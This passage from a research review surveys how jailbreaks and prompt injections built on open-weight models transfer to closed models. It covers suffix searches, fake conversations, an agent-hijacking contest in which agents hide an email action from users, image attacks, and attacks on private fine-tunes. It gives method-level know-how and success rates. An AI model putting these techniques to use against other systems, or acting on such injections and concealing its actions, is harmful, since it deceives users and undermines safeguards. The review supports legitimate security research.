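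The rates also allow 100 different suffixes per request. Another of the paper's tests, with Llama-2-13B-Chat as the target, shows how much that matters.

| Suffixes tried per request | Requests broken | Expected if each try had an independent 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The generator works mainly by producing many weak suffixes that fail more or less independently. On GPT-4o, a 45% success rate over 100 independent tries could come from a success rate as low as 0.6% per try. Sampling the suffixes takes almost no compute, but a provider could easily notice a hundred versions of one harmful request, each ending in gibberish.

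### Attacks in ordinary language

Readable text has transferred better than suffixes in recent tests. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes a fake conversation leading up to a harmful request, including fake earlier replies from the assistant. The target model receives the whole conversation at once and answers the last message. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 5, and the program uses earlier attempts and their scores as examples when it writes the next version.

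The program doesn't use gradients or probabilities, but open weights let an attacker run its 100 attempts per request in private. The researchers took 40 conversations that had received the top score on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
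| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with modest extra research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 26 of the 40 conversations outright, while no OpenAI or Google model refused more than 4.

The judge is a weak point because it was gpt-oss-120b, the same model on which the program had developed the attacks, and its scores had also decided which 40 to keep. A search that optimizes for one judge's scores tends to find answers that judge overrates. But Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used the same judge for all five targets, so the gap between providers is more reliable than any single percentage. The gap is also too wide to be chance. With 40 attacks, 17.5% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 32%, and 70% with about 55% to 82%.

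The attack also needs an interface that accepts messages in the assistant's name. Many APIs do, but a person typing into an ordinary chat app can't send them. When the researchers put the same text in a single user message to gpt-oss-120b, the success rate, counting scores of 4 or more, fell from 90% to 72%, and the rate of top scores fell from 74% to 38%.

gpt-oss-120b made a good surrogate because it was the hardest of the four open models in the study to attack. Conversations that had worked on it succeeded on Qwen3-8B 70% of the time, while those that had worked on Qwen3-8B succeeded on gpt-oss-120b 2% of the time.

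### From weaker models to stronger ones

A public competition in 2026 produced far more data of this kind. The security company Gray Swan AI offered $40,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. 8,648 of the attempts succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and hide this from the user in its reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it.

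Individual attempts rarely worked, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then picked 2,679 of the successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models and two more.

| Where the attack had first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open weights) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |
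| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (source) | 44–81% |

An attacker who relies on open weights is limited to the attacks in the top row. The attacks that spread most widely were the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, which nobody outside Anthropic could have practised on a private copy. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, attacks that had beaten Qwen seem to have done no better than contestants' direct attempts, which succeeded 0.5% of the time.

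Closed weights did not by themselves protect a model from the replayed attacks. The full set succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, compared with 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are both closed. Each rate includes attacks that contestants first used on that same model, but these are a small part of the set.

People wrote these attacks by hand, without using any model's weights, so the competition isn't direct evidence about suffixes or gradients. Its results may also overstate transfer, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical injections that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

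Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally worked on. Even for the Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was only somewhere above 50%. A transfer rate of 44% may therefore be nearly as high as the attacks' repeat success rate on their original model.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar imbalance with a different design. They built agents that use copies of six websites, among them Gmail and Amazon, and planted persuasive text with a button or link on the pages. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked. All six models faced the same 630 combinations of task and planted text, so the researchers could simply count which ones worked on both models of a pair:

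T(A→B) = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A|

where S_A is the set of injections that worked on model A. By this measure, 88.8% of the injections that beat GPT-5 also beat the open model DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1 also beat GPT-5.

Both percentages describe the same overlap. GPT-5 was vulnerable to 80 injections and DeepSeek-R1 to 273, with about 71 in common. That overlap is 88.8% of GPT-5's total and 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's. Dividing the same overlap by a smaller total always gives a higher percentage, so the difference alone isn't evidence of anything special about attacks on strong models.

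A fairer measure is how much it helps an attacker to know that an injection worked on an open model. The baseline for comparison is that an injection picked at random succeeded against GPT-5 about 13% of the time.

| What the attacker knows about the injection | Chance that it also beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| It beat DeepSeek-R1 | 26% |
| It beat gpt-oss-120b | 38% |
| It beat Llama 4 Maverick | 57% |

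Testing on an open model first would have at least doubled the attacker's chances, and in the best case more than quadrupled them, without any queries to GPT-5. Attacks on Qwen did much worse against Claude in the competition. Korgul and colleagues used fixed templates and needed only a click, while contestants had to make the model take a specific action and conceal it.

Llama 4 Maverick has open weights, yet only 17% of the injections worked on it, fewer than on any other model except GPT-5. It also completed just 22% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5, so some injections may have failed only because it couldn't use the websites. It was still the best of the three filters.

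### Images

Many models now accept images as well as text. Two studies seem to disagree about whether attacks through images transfer.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports discouraging results for attackers. The researchers used gradients to adjust an image until a model shown the image would answer harmful questions, and they tested this on more than 40 open models. The image always worked on the model they had optimised it for, usually within 500 steps, and one image worked for many different questions. It did almost nothing to other models, even those with the same image-reading component or the same underlying language model. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

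The exception was near-twins, models that had started from identical components and differed only in having seen extra training data. An image raised the harmfulness of their answers, as scored by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. An image built against eight near-twins of a target reached almost the maximum score on most targets, but an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-twins of a closed model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open targets and don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

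In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attacked three closed models without querying them beforehand, and reported success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They computed the changes to the pictures on eight open image encoders (the components that turn a picture into numbers) and used an open model, Qwen3-VL, to find which parts of a picture most affected its description.

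Their goal, however, was to alter one photograph so that a model would describe it as if it were another. In one example, the model had to describe a picture of water birds as a rusty metal object lying in water. This doesn't require a model to break its rules, so safety training doesn't make it resist. The two studies are compatible because an altered image can mislead many models about what it shows without getting them to answer harmful questions. The new result would matter for a product that acts on a model's reading of a picture, but it has little bearing on jailbreaks.

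The standard of success was also loose. An attack counted as successful if the model's caption for the altered image scored at least 0.3 for similarity to its caption for the intended image. People who checked 300 cases agreed with the automatic result 93.7% of the time, but success rates were much lower under a stricter test, in which GPT-4o looked for three keywords from the intended image.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
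|---|---|---|---|
| Caption similar enough | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| At least one keyword | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| At least two keywords | 35% | 26% | 24% |
| All three keywords | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| Caption similar enough, best earlier method | 96% | 84% | 20% |

Most of the successful attacks conveyed only one element of the intended picture, not the whole scene. The method improved on earlier ones on Claude but not on GPT-5 or Gemini. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tried a version that sends the target 121 queries per image to learn what it attends to. This added only four to six percentage points, so for this goal the attacker needed little beyond an open surrogate.

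### The measured rates side by side

The table lists results for attacks that started from open models. Rates for GPT-5 alone range from under 2% to 93%, so whether an attack transfers to a given model depends on the attack.

| Work | Date | Attack | Source | Target and success rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2023 | GCG suffixes, any of 4 | Vicuna, Guanaco | GPT-3.5 86.6%; GPT-4 46.9%; Claude 2 2.1% | Whether the reply attempted the task |
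| Meade and colleagues | 2024 | GCG suffixes | Vicuna, Guanaco, Llama 2 and others | Open models: inconsistent, often 0%; GPT-4: little | Llama-Guard |
| Hofer and colleagues | 2026 | Universal GCG injections | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7%; GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under 2% | Program |
| *SALSA* | November 2026 | Generated suffixes, any of 100 | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 99%; GPT-4o 45% | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
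| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | 2026 | Fake conversations | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 70%; Gemini 3 Flash 70%; Claude Opus 4.7 17.5% | gpt-oss-120b |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 2026 | Handwritten injections | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 1%; Claude Opus 4.5 0% | Program and language model |
| Korgul and colleagues | 2025 | Template injections | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 26%; Claude Sonnet 3.7 39% | A click |
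| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2024 | Image jailbreaks | Over 40 open models | Other open models: little or none | Claude 3 Opus |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | October 2026 | Images that change a description | Open image encoders | GPT-5 93%; Gemini 3.5 Flash 81%; Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% | Caption similarity |

The newest closed models covered here are Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and attacks may succeed at different rates on later releases. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

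### What a low transfer rate rules out

If 1% of attacks transfer, an attacker who has one attack string and can try it only once will almost certainly fail. This applies to many attackers, including one who finds a jailbreak on a laptop and hopes it will work right away on the best-defended closed model.

An attacker who can try many strings may succeed even if each one is unlikely to work. If a hundred strings each have an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. However, the provider would receive all hundred and might notice the attack. Attackers who plant text where many assistants will read it avoid this problem. An injection that works 2% of the time would succeed about 200 times if 10,000 assistants read it.

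Averages can also hide a few attacks that work well. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of the attacks in the competition's replay, so about 67 succeeded. The 0% success rate for attacks from Qwen has a margin of error. The 13 models contributed an average of about 206 attacks each, and no successes in 206 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

A measured success rate depends on the attack method and the source models as much as on the target. On GPT-4o, suffixes from AmpleGCG-Plus, an older generator, succeeded on 1% of requests when it had learned only from attacks on Llama 2. Adding attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco raised that to 22%, and *SALSA*'s generator reached 45% with the same number of tries. Among image attacks that didn't query Claude Sonnet 4.6, a change of method alone raised the best success rate on that model from 20% to 64%.

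## Why do some attacks transfer and others fail?

When a new method of altering images more than triples the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cause must be the attack or the models used to build it, because the target hasn't changed. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations for why attacks transfer, and some experiments support more than one.

### Similar models and strong attacks

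In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the published version of their 2025 study, Angell, Brinkmann and He tested whether an attack transfers better if it works very well on the surrogate, and whether it transfers better between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways. They used 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, and combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with a public set of harmful requests to make 10,329 attacks.

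An attack's strength is its average score over ten sampled replies, each scored from 0 to 1, and its success is the best of those scores. An attack that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Strength was measured on the surrogate and success on the target, where a score of at least 0.5 counted as a break.

Comparing how two models represent text is harder, because the third number in one model's internal state has nothing to do with the third number in another's. Angell and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model, recorded the internal state about four fifths of the way up the layers, and linked each instruction to the 100 others with the closest states. The similarity of two models is the number of links they have in common divided by the number of links found in either:

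similarity = |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|

Suppose we link each of four prompts, one each about bread, soup, taxes and mortgages, to its two nearest neighbours. If model A places them at the corners of a square in that order, its links are the sides bread–soup, soup–taxes, taxes–mortgages and mortgages–bread. If model B also places them in a square but swaps taxes and mortgages, its links are bread–soup, soup–mortgages, mortgages–taxes and taxes–bread. The models share two of the six distinct links (bread–soup and taxes–mortgages), so their similarity is one third.

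The 20 models form 380 pairs, counting each direction separately. For each pair, the researchers measured how often an attack that broke the target had been stronger on the surrogate than one that failed. No pair of very similar models scored badly. Some dissimilar pairs also scored well, so in this sample similarity was enough for good transfer but wasn't necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights, but there are only six of those and three are 70-billion-weight Llamas, so some of this may just be because those three belong to the same family.

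This measure compares rankings, so a surrogate could score well by putting attacks in nearly the right order even if hardly any of them work on the target.

The kind of attack also mattered. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than those that write the request in a cipher. The paper proposes that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Part of the difference may simply be that a model can't answer a request hidden in a cipher it can't decode.

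### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Similar models may be vulnerable to the same attacks for a reason other than their similarity, such as having learned from the same data. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar and checked whether transfer improved.

They did this by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The teacher received only harmless instructions, 52,000 in all, and the student trained on its answers. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, so they added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data.

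The researchers tried three pairs of teacher and student models, each pair drawn from two different families. Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen 2.5 14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few of the original pairs had a similarity above 0.5. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student worked on the teacher more often after distillation. This was true of both known jailbreaks and new suffixes that the researchers found by running GCG on the student.

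So distillation improves transfer, but it is less certain that it does so by making the models' representations more similar. A student also picks up the teacher's habits of wording and layout, which could help an attack transfer. Similarity also rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues think the curves differ because they measured similarity at only one layer, while an attack has to pass through the whole model.

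Papernot and colleagues did much the same thing to image classifiers in 2016, when they trained a surrogate on a commercial service's labels. A person who can query a closed language model can likewise collect its answers to harmless questions, which don't trigger refusals. But the teachers in this experiment were all open models with at most 27 billion weights. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a surrogate trained on a closed model's answers and reports success rates of up to 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that ordinary suffixes had already broken nearly as often.

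### Two runs of the same training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models trained on the same data break on the same jailbreaks, as they should if models share weaknesses because they learned from the same data. The study used small models with 1 billion weights. It started from 75 base models, three for each of 25 data mixtures. The three models for each mixture differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Two copies of each base model then went through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, for 150 models in total.

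Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt got past a refusal in one model with how often it did in the other. They also counted a prompt as reliable for a model if it worked at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other |
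|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The training data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing the data hardly mattered once the run was different. Chang and colleagues even did one run twice with the same seed and type of hardware, so that only rounding differences and similar GPU effects could separate the two. The resulting models correlated at 0.851. Numerical differences that only occasionally change a single reply can, over a training run, produce a model with noticeably different weak points.

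A correlation of 0.779 between models trained on different data is high. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 92% as often on a model trained on other data, so an attacker who carries over a large batch of good attacks would lose little. Carrying over a single favourite could easily disappoint, because the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the best on another model trained on the same data in only 27% of pairs.

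Some of the agreement between models comes from attacks that are strong everywhere and requests that are easy everywhere. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the gap in agreement between models with a shared base and models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The remaining effect, how well a particular template fits a particular request, was much more specific to one run. A GCG suffix tuned to a single request on a single model probably depends heavily on this fit, which would help explain why such suffixes transfer poorly.

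All the models in the main comparison had the same safety training, so correlations between unrelated commercial models could be much lower. Any reply that wasn't a refusal also counted as a successful attack, whether or not it was useful to an attacker.

### Attacks on text and attacks on internal states

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, while attacks on its internal states transfer only if the two models arrange those states in nearly the same way.

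Their proof uses two simple networks that give identical outputs. The first turns an input x into an internal state φ(x) and computes its output as f(x) = w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second stores the same information in different coordinates:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so w̃·φ̃(x) = w·φ(x) for every x. Any change to x therefore affects both networks equally, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly. Now let the attacker add δ to the internal state. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which is usually a different number.

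Suppose the internal state has two entries and the first network takes its output from the first entry. The second network stores the same two entries in the opposite order and takes its output from the second entry. Adding 5 to the first entry raises the first network's output by 5 but doesn't change the second network's output.

With thousands of entries, an accidental match is very unlikely. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the best attack's effect falls to about √(2/(πH)) of the original when it is moved from the first network to the second, or about 1.2% for H = 4,096. The remaining effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

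Gupta and colleagues then trained ten real image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Pixel changes made to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often or slightly less, but changes to its internal states mostly failed on the others. For language models, they optimised 80 embeddings to place in front of a request and gave the same embeddings to other models with internal states of the same size. The embeddings mostly failed to make those models more harmful. The exception was a set of 13 differently fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, on which the embeddings often worked as well as on the original.

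The same idea might explain why Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't get image jailbreaks to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the study, compares how text and images enter a model. Text arrives as discrete tokens, while an image passes through a projector, which each model learns for itself and which converts the picture into numbers the language model can use. Two models may therefore turn the same altered pixels into unrelated internal states. Gupta and colleagues ran GCG on pairs of models from the same collection where image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. Some of the resulting text suffixes worked on up to 100% of requests on some other models but did nothing on others. An attack they optimised on the projector's output also transferred.

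This explains well why the projector is a barrier, but the general rule is less certain. An image is an input, and altered pixels transfer between image classifiers. Calling images an attack on internal states when they go into a language model comes close to choosing the label because the attack failed to transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports image jailbreaks that transfer, provided the search limits what the altered image can look like. Without those limits, the image worked on the surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, but failed on other models.

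Text attacks don't necessarily transfer either. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG suffixes, which are text, almost never worked on GPT-5. The proof assumes that both networks compute exactly the same function, but two models with different safety training compute different functions.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

A search that runs long enough on one model can exploit details that no other model has. That would explain why transfer to closed models rose and then fell as Zou and colleagues continued their GCG search. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes poor transfer to this kind of overfitting to the source model's weights.

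*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the failure to transfer back to the target opening that GCG tries to make likely. To match an opening such as "Sure, here is a limerick about cats", the model has to start with that phrase even if it would normally start with a title or the first line, and it has to match every token, including punctuation and line breaks. Neither requirement has much to do with getting a limerick, and models differ in how they start and format answers. When asked for numbered steps, Llama 3 puts the step labels in bold after a blank line and Llama 2 doesn't, so a suffix that forces one model's layout conflicts with the other's usual layout.

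They removed the first demand by including the wanted opening in the prompt, which gives the model the words to begin with. They removed the second by computing the loss on only the first few tokens of that opening. They searched for attacks on Llama 3 8B with 20 harmful requests, tested them on 200, and used a fine-tuned Llama 2 model as the judge. The figures are the percentage of requests on which one universal attack succeeded, averaged over three runs.

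| Model | GCG with the usual demands | Both demands removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4% | 50.3% |

Most of the gain came from telling the model how to begin, which alone raised the average to 44.8%.

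In the last row, the attack became much better on its own source as well as on the targets. The average target rate was 58% of the source rate before the change and 59% after it, so in this experiment transfer rose in proportion to the attack's strength on its source, as Angell and colleagues would predict. The higher target rates alone therefore don't show that the change reduced overfitting. With Llama 2 7B as the source, however, the ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which does suggest less overfitting.

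The clearest evidence comes from varying how much of the opening counts towards the loss. When only two tokens counted, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of requests on Llama 3, the surrogate, and 21% on Llama 2. When the whole opening counted, it succeeded on 71.8% on Llama 3 but only 2.5% on Llama 2. An attacker who tested only on Llama 3 would have seen a modest decline and missed the near-total loss of transfer.

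### What a working suffix does inside the model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, on four open models with 1 to 13 billion weights. This produced 10,000 suffixes per model, and they tried each one on the 99 requests it wasn't made for. Llama 3 70B judged the replies, and it agreed with human judgments in 98.65% of the cases that people checked.

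Three of the properties they measured involve the refusal direction, the same direction that abliteration removes from a model. The first is how far the request alone points along it. The second, which they call the suffix push, is how far the suffix moves the internal state h back along the refusal direction r:

push = r·h(request) − r·h(request with suffix)

The third is how far the suffix moves the state sideways, at right angles to r. If r = (1, 0) and the suffix moves the state from (3, 4) to (1, 6), the push is 2 and the sideways shift is also 2.

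A stronger push predicted success on all four models. With the other properties at their averages, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 3B and about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B. On three of the models, suffixes were less likely to work on requests that pointed more strongly towards refusal. The sideways shift mattered less, and on two models a larger shift predicted less success once the other properties were taken into account. A suffix found for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another with a similar meaning.

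Most of these results come from reusing a suffix on a different request to the same model. Ball and colleagues also transferred suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The push again predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to tell whether it did there.

It isn't clear how much a suffix's push away from refusal causes it to transfer, because a model that is about to comply will usually have moved away from refusal whatever the cause. Rewarding GCG for a larger push on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate over 40,000 combinations from 1.38% to 2.14% at best, and rewarding it too heavily lowered the rate to about 1%. Rewording requests so that they pointed less towards refusal helped only slightly. If the push were the main reason suffixes transfer, optimizing for it directly should have raised the success rate more.

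The push away from the refusal direction fits well with the argument by Gupta and colleagues. Two models' refusal directions may have nothing in common as lists of numbers, so an attacker can't copy a change of state from one model to the other. But text that pushes each model away from its own refusal direction would work on both.

### Fragile features in the data

An older theory comes from work on image classifiers. According to Ball and colleagues' summary, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust" features, which makes them vulnerable to the same attacks. These features are patterns that help predict the right answer but that an attacker can easily change. Suppose photographs of cats happen to have a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack. Relying on the texture improves the results of any classifier trained on such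 photographs, so two classifiers may both learn to use it. Someone who adds the texture to a picture of a dog can then fool both.

A likely reason attacks transfer between language models is that they exploit habits all the models pick up from ordinary text. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of many jailbreaks, the attack that transferred best succeeded on average about 43% of the time on models it wasn't built for. The paper attributes this to models' tendency to go on agreeing once a reply begins with a word like "sure", which GCG and prefilling also exploit. That tendency is useful almost everywhere, so training on text will keep producing it.

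Chang and colleagues found that two runs on identical data shared only slightly more weaknesses than two runs on different data. This counts against a simple version of this theory but doesn't refute it, because all 25 mixtures were large collections of text that may well contain the same fragile patterns. That overlap would also explain why even runs on different data shared as many weaknesses as they did. The theory explains the weaknesses that runs share better than those that vary from run to run.

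### When the surrogate is much weaker than the target

A surrogate can be weaker than its target because it has fewer weights or because it refuses less reliably. The explanations have different implications for these two cases.

If transfer depends on similarity, a small surrogate can work well as long as it represents text the way the target does. This seems to hold within a model family. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns by trial and error which known jailbreaks to use, and finds that what it learns on small models transfers quite effectively to larger ones in the same family. The prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues built on Qwen3-4B also kept most of their success on a Qwen model eight times the size.

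A small model can probably stand in for a large one only to a limited extent. Angell and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity limits how closely it can match its teacher through distillation, and found that attacks from their larger students transferred much better after distillation. For images, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* compared surrogates with 2 and 7 billion weights against targets with up to 32 billion and also found that the surrogate's size affected transfer.

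Weak refusals seem to be the bigger handicap. Nearly any attack works on a model like Vicuna, so the strength scores cluster near the top and the attacker can't use them to predict which attacks would work on a tougher target. The work on suffix push gives another reason to expect this. A small push is enough to make a weakly defended model comply, and a search that stops there may fall well short of what a stronger model requires. That would explain the lopsided results between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, and the similar imbalance in the tests on closed models.

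Reducing overfitting without changing the surrogate seems to help most against targets that were already weak. After Yang and colleagues removed both demands, their attack worked on Vicuna and Qwen2 about as often as on its source model. It still succeeded only 13.5% of the time on GPT-4, so something other than overfitting must be protecting the stronger models.

The argument about inputs and internal states is little help here. It rules out copying internal changes from an unrelated surrogate, but it predicts transfer of text attacks only for models that behave alike, and a model that refuses reliably behaves differently from one that doesn't. Under the fragile-features theory, attacks should transfer if the stronger model still relies on the same patterns, but the theory doesn't establish whether more safety training removes those patterns.

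These accounts suggest that attacks transfer better when they are written in ordinary language and developed on a surrogate that is hard to break. The fake conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed on gpt-oss-120b met both conditions, and they did far better on GPT-5 than GCG injections developed on a 4-billion-weight model. The conversations worked equally often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so OpenAI having made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 probably doesn't explain the result. Outsiders can't measure how similar any of these closed models is to an open one, because doing so requires the closed model's internal states.

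## How exposed are products built on published weights?

An attacker who targets a closed model has to hope that some open model resembles it. When a company builds its product on an open model, the attacker knows which model to study. If the company runs the weights unchanged, anyone can download the same weights, and the product differs from that copy only in what is added around the model, such as a hidden system prompt. An attacker can therefore search for exploits using the target's own weights, as *Claudini* did with Meta-SecAlign-70B. The same is true of any open safeguard model that the product relies on.

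Many companies instead fine-tune an open model on their own data and keep the new weights private. An attacker then has only the original open model. Its usefulness to the attacker depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model's weak points.

### From a public base to a private fine-tune

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested an attacker who has full access to the public base model but never queries the fine-tuned one. The attacker knows which base the company used, but not its training data or settings. The base is often easy to find out. Tan and colleagues note that companies such as Replit and Phind have said publicly that they fine-tuned well-known open models, and that other researchers have identified a model's base from its answers with over 90% accuracy.

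Researchers took eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each one on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. Without an attack, the fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then ran GCG on the base models to find attack prompts for 100 harmful requests, and tried those prompts on the fine-tuned models. Prompts found on a fine-tuned model's own base worked clearly better than prompts found on unrelated bases.

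The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, according to a judge model. Figures for fine-tunes are averages over all five. A prompt built on the base model counted as a success only if it worked on both the base model and the fine-tune.

| Base model | GCG on the base | GCG prompts from the base, tried on fine-tunes | GCG run on the fine-tunes themselves | Attack designed to survive fine-tuning, tried on fine-tunes |
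|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

GCG did about as well on the fine-tuned models as on their bases when it had access to the fine-tuned weights, so fine-tuning hadn't made the models harder to attack. But prompts found on a base model kept only 36% to 56% of their success on its fine-tunes. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private therefore helped against plain GCG, because the attacker had to search on a base model that differed slightly from the target.

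Tan and colleagues then designed an attack that accounts for fine-tuning. The attacker makes or downloads a few other fine-tunes of the same base model and checks which jailbreaks still work on them. The attacker then trains a simple classifier to recognise those jailbreaks from the base model's internal states, and runs a search that favours prompts the classifier rates as likely to work after fine-tuning.

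This attack did better on the fine-tunes than GCG did with access to the fine-tuned weights. Part of the gain came from the attack being stronger to begin with, since it succeeded 96% of the time on the Llama 3 8B base, compared with 34% for GCG. But it also transferred better, keeping 79% of its success on that model's fine-tunes, while GCG kept 36%. A cruder approach also helped, which was to run GCG jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tuned Llama 2. This raised GCG's success on the Llama 2 7B fine-tunes from 24.4% to 40.2%.

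Some developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The attack succeeded on 66% to 85% of requests against these models, about as often as against ordinary fine-tunes on the same data. Further training on human preferences lowered the range to 54% to 76%.

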